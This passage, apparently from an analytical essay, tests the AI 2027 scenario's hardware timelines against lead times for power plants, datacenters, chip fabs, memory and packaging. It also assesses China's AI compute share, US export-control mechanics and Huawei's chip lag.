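| Build a very large datacenter or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Building a factory takes about four years longer than buying chips and requires a little over a thousand times the investment. Epoch AI rounds this to one extra year of lead time per tenfold increase in investment, the adjustment that pushed back the 10 GW date.

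The rule slows growth because investors do not know what the next tenfold increase will earn. Epoch AI expects them to pay for one step, put the resulting AI on the market, and see the revenue before committing to the next. The longer each step takes to build, the longer they wait for that evidence.

OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025. If that stock grows 2.2-fold a year, it reaches $160 billion after three years and $1 trillion after a little more than five, in late 2030. The increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, or about 1.8 factors of ten. If each factor of ten delayed completion by only a year, the trillion-dollar cluster would be finished in 2032.

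Epoch AI arrives at 2035 by letting the delays accumulate, so each new round is delayed longer than the last. It describes this adjustment without giving a formula. Adding two years for the first tenfold increase and three for the rest gives about 4.5 years, which does lead to 2035. More than half of the delay therefore comes from assuming that companies wait for one round to finish before starting the next, and that assumption is less well supported than the table.

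OpenAI leased its 10 GW campus when its total capacity was only around 2 GW. Orders like that overlap, so their lead times run concurrently rather than adding together.

Epoch AI lists several weaknesses in its own argument. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns before a product is on sale. Enough money or political will could shorten construction, as xAI showed with Colossus, and automation might too. Developers can also start seeking permits before the funding is in place. The rule applies to a company's total computing power, so a company could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share.

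The effect might also be half as large. Epoch AI says that each tenfold increase could add 4 months instead of 8, although its headline estimate is one year. Halving the 4.5-year delay would put the trillion-dollar cluster in early 2033. The delay could also be longer, because Epoch AI may have missed bottlenecks such as training enough workers.

A trillion dollars may also buy less than 100 GW. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that 100 GW of datacenters would cost "many trillions". If so, Epoch AI's dates are too early for the full 100 GW.

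### Avoiding the queue

Datacenter builders have an obvious reply to the five-year wait, which is to stop waiting. They can generate power on site, store it in batteries, or agree to use less when the grid is short. Each of these removes some of the delays:

| | Delays it removes | Delays that remain |
|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | Interconnection study, network upgrades | Turbines or engines, air permits, pipeline, construction |
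| Batteries | Upgrades needed only for peak hours | Whatever generates the power that charges them |
| Flexible demand | Part of the study and upgrades, where the grid has spare hours | New generation once those hours run out |

On-site gas has the best record. xAI opened Colossus quickly partly by using truck-mounted turbines, and it had installed more than 500 MW of turbines near its datacenters by the time SemiAnalysis described the strategy. SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 400 MW site six months early is worth more than $2 billion. Top developers now plan on-site plants of 5 GW or more in Texas, where permits are easier to get.

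The cost of generating power is not much of an obstacle. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, puts the unit costs of some supply options far above those of a large grid-connected gas plant. But generation is only about 7% of a datacenter's cost, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, so the owner can afford to pay double to get power sooner.

The owner cannot easily buy more turbines. Building power plants on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but not the wait for turbines, although smaller turbines and engines widen the choice of supplier. The cluster's 100 GW equals five years of GE Vernova's current worldwide shipments. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimated that all three big makers together would sell only about 100 GW in five years, which now looks too low. It also calculated that an extra $100 billion from the cloud companies would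 cover 20 years of the makers' capital spending at current rates.

A large enough payment to turbine makers could finance new factories as well as earlier delivery, which makes it the most promising way to meet Aschenbrenner's 2030 date. The factories would take time to build, though, and the turbines would have to arrive by about 2029 to leave time for installation.

Flexible demand helps more at the start. Savalia's *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (2026) argues that customers who are ready to reduce their use will get power faster. Regulators are becoming more open to the idea. In June 2026 FERC approved a conditional service for large loads at the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions*, 2026). A flexible datacenter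 can use capacity that stands idle except on the hottest and coldest days. But a 100 GW cluster would consume a fifth of the country's electricity, and most of that would have to come from new plants.

### One site, one company or the whole country

Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that it would be "a lot easier" to spread the power over 100 locations. The feasibility of a 100-gigawatt cluster by 2030 depends heavily on whether its power is spread out like this.

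The claim fails if the cluster has to be on one site. The largest datacenter in mid-2026 drew about 1 GW, so the size of the largest site would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030. At the recent pace of 2.3-fold a year, it would get there only around the beginning of 2032, and the sites now under way will not keep up that pace. A single site would also need pipelines carrying about 40% of the gas that the Marcellus and Utica fields now produce, and dozens of large power plants side by side, whose turbines would still have to be supplied even if every permit and environmental review were removed.

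Spreading the 100 GW over many sites solves the pipeline problem and lets developers build ordinary plants in parallel, but one company would still need most of the country's construction capacity. If it had 10 GW at the end of 2027, already a tight target, it would have to add 30 GW a year for three years. Goldman Sachs expects the whole industry to add 36.3 GW in 2027. This plan also fails unless the industry grows several times over.

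For all AI datacenters in the United States, 100 GW by the end of 2030 is *tight*. Starting from the 50 GW that Dean's supplement gives for December 2027, builders would have to add about 17 GW a year, the same pace needed to reach the 50 GW. The electricity could come from a mix of new gas, solar and batteries, on-site generators, and existing plants running in hours when they have spare capacity. Most of the gas plants needed are already in the queue, so the number of connection agreements signed and turbines delivered over the next year will be a good early test.

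## Ten times more AI chips by the end of 2027

The datacenter and power figures in *AI 2027* depend on a forecast of how many chips the industry can make. Dean estimates that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and will have 100 million in December 2027, which is about 2.25-fold growth a year.

He multiplies two trends to get this rate. Designers get about 1.35 times as much computing power out of the same area of silicon each year, and manufacturers make about 1.65 times as much silicon for AI chips. Year by year, in millions except for the second row:

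| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI silicon made, in H100-sized chips | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing power per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Production in H100-equivalents | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at year end | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

For 2027, 25 million H100-sized chips with 2.4 times the H100's computing power per area make 60 million H100-equivalents.

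The 1.35 figure is a historical trend from Epoch AI, which Dean checks against Nvidia's plans. He expects Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in the second half of 2026, to have six times the raw performance of the H100. Rubin uses about 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of silicon area improves 2.5-fold over three years, or 1.35-fold a year. He adds a little in 2027 for chips that AI companies design themselves.

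Production in 2027 makes up 60% of the final stock, so the forecast is sensitive to delay. If everything arrived three months late, the world would have about 80 million H100-equivalents in December 2027 instead of 100 million.

### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip needs three scarce components or processes, and a different set of factories supplies each.

The logic die is the part of an AI chip that does the calculations. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic dies. It prints many dies on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts them apart. Manufacturers name each generation of the manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), and the best AI chips of 2025 and 2026 use the 5nm and 3nm generations.

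High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds data to the logic die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it by stacking ordinary memory (DRAM) chips.

TSMC joins logic dies and memory stacks by setting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, an advanced packaging process it calls CoWoS. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packages it about 8 weeks before. So a wafer has to be ready by about September 2027 to count towards the December total.

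Dean expected packaging and memory to limit how fast AI chip production could grow. TSMC and SK Hynix each planned to grow capacity about 1.6-fold a year, but both had expanded 2.5-fold in 2024, so he assumed they would beat their plans and double capacity every year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and need taller memory stacks, which gives growth of roughly 1.65-fold a year.

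### How long a new fab takes

TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it moved the date to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, but it began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement.

TSMC's second Arizona fab is on a similar schedule. The company announced it in December 2022 as a 3nm plant. According to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the building is finished and volume production will start in the second half of 2027, four and a half to five years after the announcement.

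Construction takes up only part of the four to five years that Epoch AI estimates for a new leading-edge fab. It puts construction at about three years for TSMC in Arizona and found an average of two and a half years for American fabs between 2010 and 2020. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* gives two to three years. The rest of the time goes to getting permits before construction and, afterwards, to installing the machines and raising the yield, the share of chips that work.

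Developing a new process takes longer still. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a generation such as A14, due in 2028, build the capacity and ramp it up.

A company can also add machines to a fab it already has. The hardest to get are the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI estimates that ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its equipment, and that a major upgrade takes about two years including installation and ramp-up.

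Counting back from September 2027 gives these dates:

| Way to get more logic wafers | Lead time | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|
| New leading-edge fab, everything included (Epoch AI) | 4 to 5 years | September 2022 to September 2023 |
| Fab construction only (TechSoda) | 2 to 3 years | September 2024 to September 2025 |
| Major upgrade of an existing fab (Epoch AI) | about 2 years | September 2025 |
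| Delivery of ASML equipment, before installation (Epoch AI) | 12 to 18 months | March to September 2026 |
| Giving a running line's wafers to an AI customer | none, if the chip is already in production | September 2027 |

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, it was already too late to meet its forecast by building new fabs. A fab started then would have been ready 19 to 31 months late, while an upgrade to an existing fab would have been ready with five months to spare. The silicon had to come from plants that TSMC was already running or building, and a growing share of their output had to go to AI.

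TSMC normally adds no capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but in April 2026 it responded to the shortage by announcing that it would expand 3nm production. It is converting 5nm machines to 3nm work and adding a 3nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, that should reach volume production in the first half of 2027. That is only about a year after the announcement, so TSMC must have started building the fab long before, probably by early 2025. Another 3nm fab, in Japan, will not be ready until 2028.

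### Packaging caught up first

Packaging was the quickest of the three to expand. Epoch AI uses trade estimates of TSMC's capacity, in wafers a month:

| End of | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |

TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, close to Dean's assumption. This growth suggests that TSMC can add packaging lines within a year or two, far faster than it can add fabs. Chip designers can also use other suppliers, such as Amkor and Intel.

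Memory production is slower to expand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, with memory taking over during 2025. By the second half of that year, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the ASML machines to go in them. A machine ordered in May 2026 would arrive between May and November 2027, leaving little time to increase memory output before the end of that year.

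Memory makers can get more HBM sooner by making less ordinary memory, but a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, and the newest type may take nearly four times as much, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an essay for SemiAnalysis. The essay adds that ordinary memory has become so expensive that it now pays about as well as HBM. Memory makers therefore have less reason to switch unless AI customers pay more, and Chiam and colleagues do not expect the next round of price negotiations to settle that until 2027.

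Consumers may free some capacity by buying fewer phones and computers. But a 10% fall in shipments would release only about 3% of the world's DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues think memory makers have already planned for a fall of that size.

### Were wafers really not a limit?

Dean thought logic wafers were "very unlikely" to hold back AI chips before 2028. AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 5nm and 3nm output in 2023, and those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. He calculated that even if AI production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of their capacity by 2027, without counting any new lines.

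Doubling 3% four times gives 48%, slightly more than his figure, but the difference doesn't change the argument. The projection also matched the early data. Two doublings put AI's share of the wafers at 12% in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used about 12% of the world's 3nm to 5nm wafers that year.

In 2026, nearly all the main AI chips moved to 3nm, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

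Dean's 40% includes 5nm lines, so those percentages can be compared with it only after a rough conversion. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) put TSMC's 3nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. Sixty percent of that is about 1.2 million wafers a year, or 33 to 39% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million that Epoch AI counts for the 3nm to 5nm group in 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which still outsell Rubin and use an older process in the same group, would probably push the share past 40%, a year earlier than Dean allowed for. At 86%, the 3nm wafers alone would be about half of the 2025 total.

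This comparison is a little unfair to Dean, because Chiam and colleagues also count the processors and networking chips that go into AI servers, and he considered only accelerators. It is still hard to defend the idea that wafers would not be a limit, given what the industry has reported:

- In November 2025 Wei estimated that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand*.
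- On TSMC's call about its results for the last quarter of 2025, management said that wafers, and not electricity, were the main bottleneck for AI (StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).
- Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3nm lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, and say it cannot fully meet demand for two years because it has no spare cleanroom space for more machines.
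- TechNode reported in June that TSMC was planning to raise 3nm prices by up to 15%.
- All About Industries reported that Wei told shareholders the shortage would last for years.

TSMC and its suppliers gain from talk of scarcity, but TSMC has also acted on its view by raising its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. Epoch AI ranks the bottlenecks differently, with memory the tightest through 2027 and logic becoming more serious over the next few years. In both accounts, AI companies cannot get all the wafers they want.

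Dean's mistake was mainly to treat 5nm and 3nm as one pool. TSMC can convert some machines from one to the other, but a customer whose chip is designed for 3nm cannot use spare capacity on a 5nm line. His own forecast had Rubin moving to 3nm, so the crowding was foreseeable. TSMC's annual investment also did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began, so few new fabs were on their way when demand rose. Wei explained this caution by telling analysts that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real, because TSMC has to invest tens of billions of dollars in advance (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*).

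### Taking wafers from phones

AI companies can outbid other customers for wafers, so a wafer shortage need not mean too few AI chips. Phones are the next largest users of 3nm wafers, with about 437,000 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of these to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if there were enough memory and packaging. Dean counts each Rubin chip as six H100-equivalents, so this would add about 4 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of his production forecast for 2026.

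Their figures for 2027 allow a rough check of Dean's growth rate. If AI's share of 3nm output rises from 60% to 86% and total output grows by 15%, the expansion rate Dean assumes, AI gets about 1.65 times as many wafers, which matches his figure for chip production. With 1.35 times as much computing power per area, the computing power produced in 2027 would be about 2.2 times that of 2026. This leaves out AI chips still made on 5nm lines, whose production will probably grow more slowly, but there seem to be enough wafers for another doubling.

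Phone makers will have to accept the 3nm shortage. Some were already planning to move their best chips to 2nm, and Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is making them do so sooner.

### Chips sold and the total stock

Dean's 2.25 is the growth of the world's total stock of AI chips. The best recent measurement is of sales. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100 (Epoch AI).

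Comparing 2.5 directly with 2.25 would mix up sales and stock, which can grow at quite different rates for a while. After the surge of 2023, each year's sales were larger than the existing stock, so the stock tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth gradually settles to the same rate. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, the stock's growth had already slowed to 2.6-fold a year.

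It is safer to compare sales with sales and stock with stock. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of those were sold in 2025. The last two rows extend these figures, assuming 2.5-fold growth in sales. All numbers are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Made in the year (Dean) | Sold in the year (Epoch AI) | Stock at year end (Dean) | Stock at year end (Epoch AI) |
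|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | 33 (extended) | 40 | 53 (extended) |
| 2027 | 60 | 83 (extended) | 100 | 137 (extended) |

At this pace the world would pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027, a few months before Dean's date. To reach that number at the end of the year, sales would only have to double in 2026 and again in 2027.

Errors in the estimates and installation delays could narrow that margin. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a range of about 1.5-fold in either direction, and if the 20 million were too high by that much, the extended total for 2027 would be 91 million. Epoch AI also counts chips when makers deliver them, before they start running. Installation takes perhaps three months, so about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. With the same delay, the extended figures still give more than 100 million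 running chips by December 2027.

Growth may also be slowing. Epoch AI sees some sign of this in recent data, though it isn't statistically significant, and suggests the slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of July. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

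Buyers do not seem to be short of money either. Dean projects that the world will spend $600 billion on AI datacenters in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May, Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

The forecast of 100 million chips by December 2027 *fits* the lead times. Nobody has to build a fab faster than before, and sales could grow more slowly than they have been and still reach that number. Memory supply is the most likely reason the forecast would fail.

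### Slower growth after 2027

Dean expects wafer supply to become the limit after 2027, slowing growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Once 86% of 3nm wafers go to AI chips, AI chipmakers can gain little more by outbidding phone makers and other customers, so most further growth has to come from new fabs.

He does not carry the numbers past 2027, but they are easy to extend. If computing power per area keeps improving 1.35-fold a year, production grows 1.25 × 1.35 = 1.69-fold. The table compares this with production that keeps growing 2.25-fold, with the stock in millions of H100-equivalents and no chips retired:

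| End of | Stock, production up 2.25-fold a year | Stock, production up 1.69-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 |
| 2028 | 235 | 201 |
| 2029 | 539 | 372 |
| 2030 | 1,222 | 660 |

The difference is small in 2028 but nearly twofold by 2030. Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would need 15% of the world's AI chips in 2030 at the slower rate, compared with 8% at the faster one. Each tenfold increase in investment also adds a year to lead times.

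The slowdown would also affect the leading companies. Dean projects that the largest one's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027, because the total stock grows 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold, reaching 15 to 20%. A 20% share that kept growing 1.5-fold a year would reach 100% in about four years, so the company would have to slow down well before then. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic together. If they hold 20% of the world's chips and grow a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years.

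So an AI takeoff in 2027 would happen while chip supply is still growing about as fast as it has in recent years. If takeoff comes in 2029 or 2030 instead, AI companies' computing power will be growing by a smaller percentage each year, and progress will depend more on better algorithms.

The 1.25 could be too low. AI companies can move to 2nm, which TSMC has produced in volume since late 2025, and compete with phone makers for those wafers too. TSMC is also building much more than it was when Dean wrote. It plans 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, and in July 2026 it raised its investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei said the increase would pay for perhaps four or more additional fabs. But he left their schedule open, and if they take as long as the first two in Arizona, they will reach volume production in 2031.

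## A national Chinese datacenter built on controlled chips

*AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power. To make up for the shortage, the government collects as many chips as it can at one site. The Chinese storyline has four dated steps:

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise AI research and makes AI companies share information. A Centralized Development Zone opens at the Tianwan nuclear plant and gets over 80% of new chips. |
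| February 2027 | The zone holds 40% of China's AI computing power. |
| Mid-2027 | The best researchers have merged into a group led by DeepCent. |
| August 2027 | Washington tightens chip export restrictions. China has 10% of the world's computing power, more than half of it in the zone. |

The chips come from smuggling, purchases of older models and Chinese factories about three years behind the frontier. The US government controls much of that trade through export licences, which permit a seller to ship a controlled product to a given buyer abroad. So the scenario depends on how fast officials can open or close the trade and how fast crews can build the datacenter.

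### Building beside a working reactor

Dean forecasts about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. China's share would be 4.8 million, and the zone would hold about 2 million of them by February 2027. Those 2 million would need 1.4 GW at 700 watts each, Dean's figure for chips made in 2026. Chips three years behind would need closer to 2.6 GW, based on his 2023 figure. Either way, the zone would rival Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expects to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027.

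The Tianwan nuclear plant, on the coast of Jiangsu province, had six reactors running when *AI 2027* came out, with a total capacity of about 6.6 GW. Building the zone there avoids the longest wait, the roughly five years it takes to build a new reactor. Crews started building Tianwan's seventh reactor in 2021, and its owner planned to switch it on in 2026. The zone would take a fifth to two-fifths of the existing plant's output away from other customers, but China could replace that power, since it added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024.

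A datacenter next to an operating power plant can still wait years for its full power supply. Amazon bought a site next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 2024. That November, FERC rejected a connection agreement that would have let the site draw more power. Amazon and the plant's owner signed a new contract in 2025 for 1.9 GW, with the full amount due by 2032. Beijing could overrule a regulator, so the fastest builders are a fairer comparison. xAI planned to reach its first gigawatt at Colossus 2 in 12 months.

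Even at record speed, the build takes twelve months, so it would have to start by February 2026 to meet the February 2027 date. The General Secretary commits to the AI push only in mid-2026, which leaves seven or eight months and a slack of minus four or five months, so the February step *breaks* as told. The date is partly defensible, because a chart in the scenario shows the zone's share growing from zero starting in December 2025, and crews could have broken ground that early. With 14 months, the claim would be *tight*.

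The two percentages are also slightly inconsistent. If the zone starts empty in mid-2026 and takes 80% of new chips, it reaches 40% of the total only when new chips make up half of China's stock, meaning the stock has doubled. If China keeps its 12% share, its stock grows 2.25-fold a year like the world's and doubles in just over ten months, so the zone would reach 40% in April or May 2027. To get there by February, the government would also have to move in about a tenth of the chips already running elsewhere.

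Nationalising research could be faster than building the datacenter. Something similar has happened in Chinese chipmaking tools, where a state-owned company called Aishengna absorbed teams from two other lithography firms, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and was producing machines by July 2026. The scenario allows one year for merging the AI companies, compared with about three years for Aishengna, though Aishengna also had to get a difficult product working.

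The evidence from 2026 points away from a single national project. In August, Chinese officials let ByteDance and Tencent import their first Nvidia H200s under licences decided case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more memory. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 under its US licence, and most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. These chips are therefore going to two rival companies, largely abroad, rather than to a national datacenter at Tianwan.

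### How an export control takes effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. A new control goes through these stages:

- **Drafting.** BIS writes the rule and consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. Outsiders rarely see how long this takes.
- **Publication.** The rule appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual duty to publish a draft and wait for comments, so the first published version can already bind exporters.
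- **Effective date.** BIS can choose the same day or allow weeks or months. Its rules often let goods already on a ship or plane finish the journey.
- **Application.** The exporter asks for a licence, naming the buyer, the product and the quantity.
- **Review.** BIS has nine days to pass the application to other departments, which have 30 days to respond. The regulations call for a decision within 90 days, or referral to the President. The clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions or for another government to give assurances.
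- **Delivery.** The exporter still has to get the chips made, tested and through customs in both countries.

BIS can also skip publication by telling a single company in a letter that certain sales now need a licence. The order binds the company when the letter arrives.

Three decisions from 2025 and 2026 went through these stages at very different speeds:

| Decision | Announced | In force | Licences granted | Chips delivered |
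|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | April 9, 2025 | Same day | From August 2025 | Almost none |
| AI diffusion rule | January 13, 2025 | Compliance due May 15, 2025 | Withdrawn May 13, 2025 | – |
| H200 sales allowed | December 8, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | December 2025 to May 2026 | A few by July 2026 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier US export limits. A US government letter in April 2025 stopped sales immediately, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July officials promised licences, and BIS began issuing them in August, four months after the ban. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20, and hardly any sales followed.

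The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world by sorting countries into three tiers. It gave exporters 120 days to prepare. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the main limits never took effect.

The H200 decision, by contrast, loosened controls. President Trump announced it in December 2025, and five weeks later BIS switched from presuming it would refuse licences for these chips to judging applications case by case. *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars*, an unsigned guide updated in June 2026, lists the conditions. The policy covers chips with a performance score of up to 21,000, about a third above the H100's. That limit excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Sales to China may not exceed half of US shipments, an independent laboratory has to test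 the chips, and the US government takes 25% of the revenue.

BIS approved licences quickly, and perhaps under pressure. Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pushed staff to speed up approvals. By May 2026, BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. The entries in government records that a House committee released in November are still marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

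On July 14, 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent got their first chips in August. In November, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, although it still had US approval (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

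A single letter stopped H20 sales, but opening H200 sales required the exporter, the buyer and two governments to agree, and few chips had arrived after eleven months.

### What a ban leaves in place

The scenario's August 2027 step fits the timeline easily, because the White House could order it within days. Its effect would come much more slowly, because a ban stops future deliveries but doesn't remove chips already in Chinese datacenters.

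The same is true of the machines that make chips. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. These machines print chip patterns with light of a longer wavelength than the EUV machines in the newest fabs, and US pressure has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC made its much-publicised 7nm chips on DUV machines that China had stockpiled before the restrictions, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*

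A few weeks' notice before an export control takes effect can help buyers stockpile. BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory on December 2, 2024 and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Chinese buyers had been stockpiling Samsung's memory. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stockpile, together with memory smuggled in 2025, is enough for about 430,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026, two years after the ban.

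Enforcing a ban takes longer than writing one because the authorities have to find out who the real buyer is. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, finds that restrictions on named companies have some effect when officials apply them strictly, but that Chinese companies get around them by disguising the buyer. These companies can also buy a lot of capable equipment that the rules do not class as advanced.

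Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving from one year to the next.

A ban in August 2027 could leave China with about 12% less computing power in December, when the scenario reaches superintelligence, than it would otherwise have had. This estimate assumes that China's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year without a ban, or 31% in those four months, that half of the new chips come from abroad, and that the ban stops all of them immediately. That loss matters, but it is smaller than the gap that already exists. In practice the loss would be smaller than 12%, because smuggling would continue and, after Nvidia's withdrawal, few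 legal sales are left to ban.

### Where the 12% comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It puts China's share at about an eighth of the world total, using Epoch AI's global figure of 20 million. Dividing 2.8 million by 20 million gives 14%, with a range of 9% to 24%. The scenario's 12% therefore fits the evidence for late 2025.

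But the 2.8 million includes computing power that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. Dean also counts chips outside China. He estimates that China used 14% of the world's computing power in late 2024, of which about nine percentage points belonged to its four big technology companies. Most of the rest was in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where he assumes that China uses or smuggles out half of the chips. Beijing cannot move a rented chip from Malaysia to Tianwan, so the zone's 40% has to come from a smaller pool than the scenario's 12% suggests.

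Keeping the share in 2026 would be harder. China would need between 2 and 3.6 million more H100-equivalents, depending on whether the world ends the year with Dean's 40 million or the 53 million that recent sales imply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 880,000. If Huawei's chips were the only addition, China's share would fall to between 7% and 9%. All the approved American chips would add roughly another 880,000, which would still not be enough, and most have not arrived. Other Chinese makers, smugglers and foreign cloud companies would have to supply the rest.

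This is why the H200 decision mattered so much to its critics. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The scenario does not include Washington's loosening of the controls in 2026, but the omission matters little because the loosening had so little effect.

### Are Chinese chips three years behind?

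One way to measure a lag in years is to find when the leader first sold an equally good chip. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On that measure Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind, and it expects the lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030. CEIAS's *Where China's AI Chip Supply Chain Stands in 2026* puts China three to five years behind TSMC in logic chips and three to four years behind in memory. The scenario's three-year lag is therefore at the end of these estimates most favourable to China.

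Even if Huawei stays the same number of years behind Nvidia, the performance gap can widen, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than they used to. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak performance of Huawei's Ascend 950 on paper, and expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The difference in practice is probably larger, since Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware.

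Huawei also makes fewer chips, about 1.5 million in 2026 compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Multiplying the number of chips by their performance, Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

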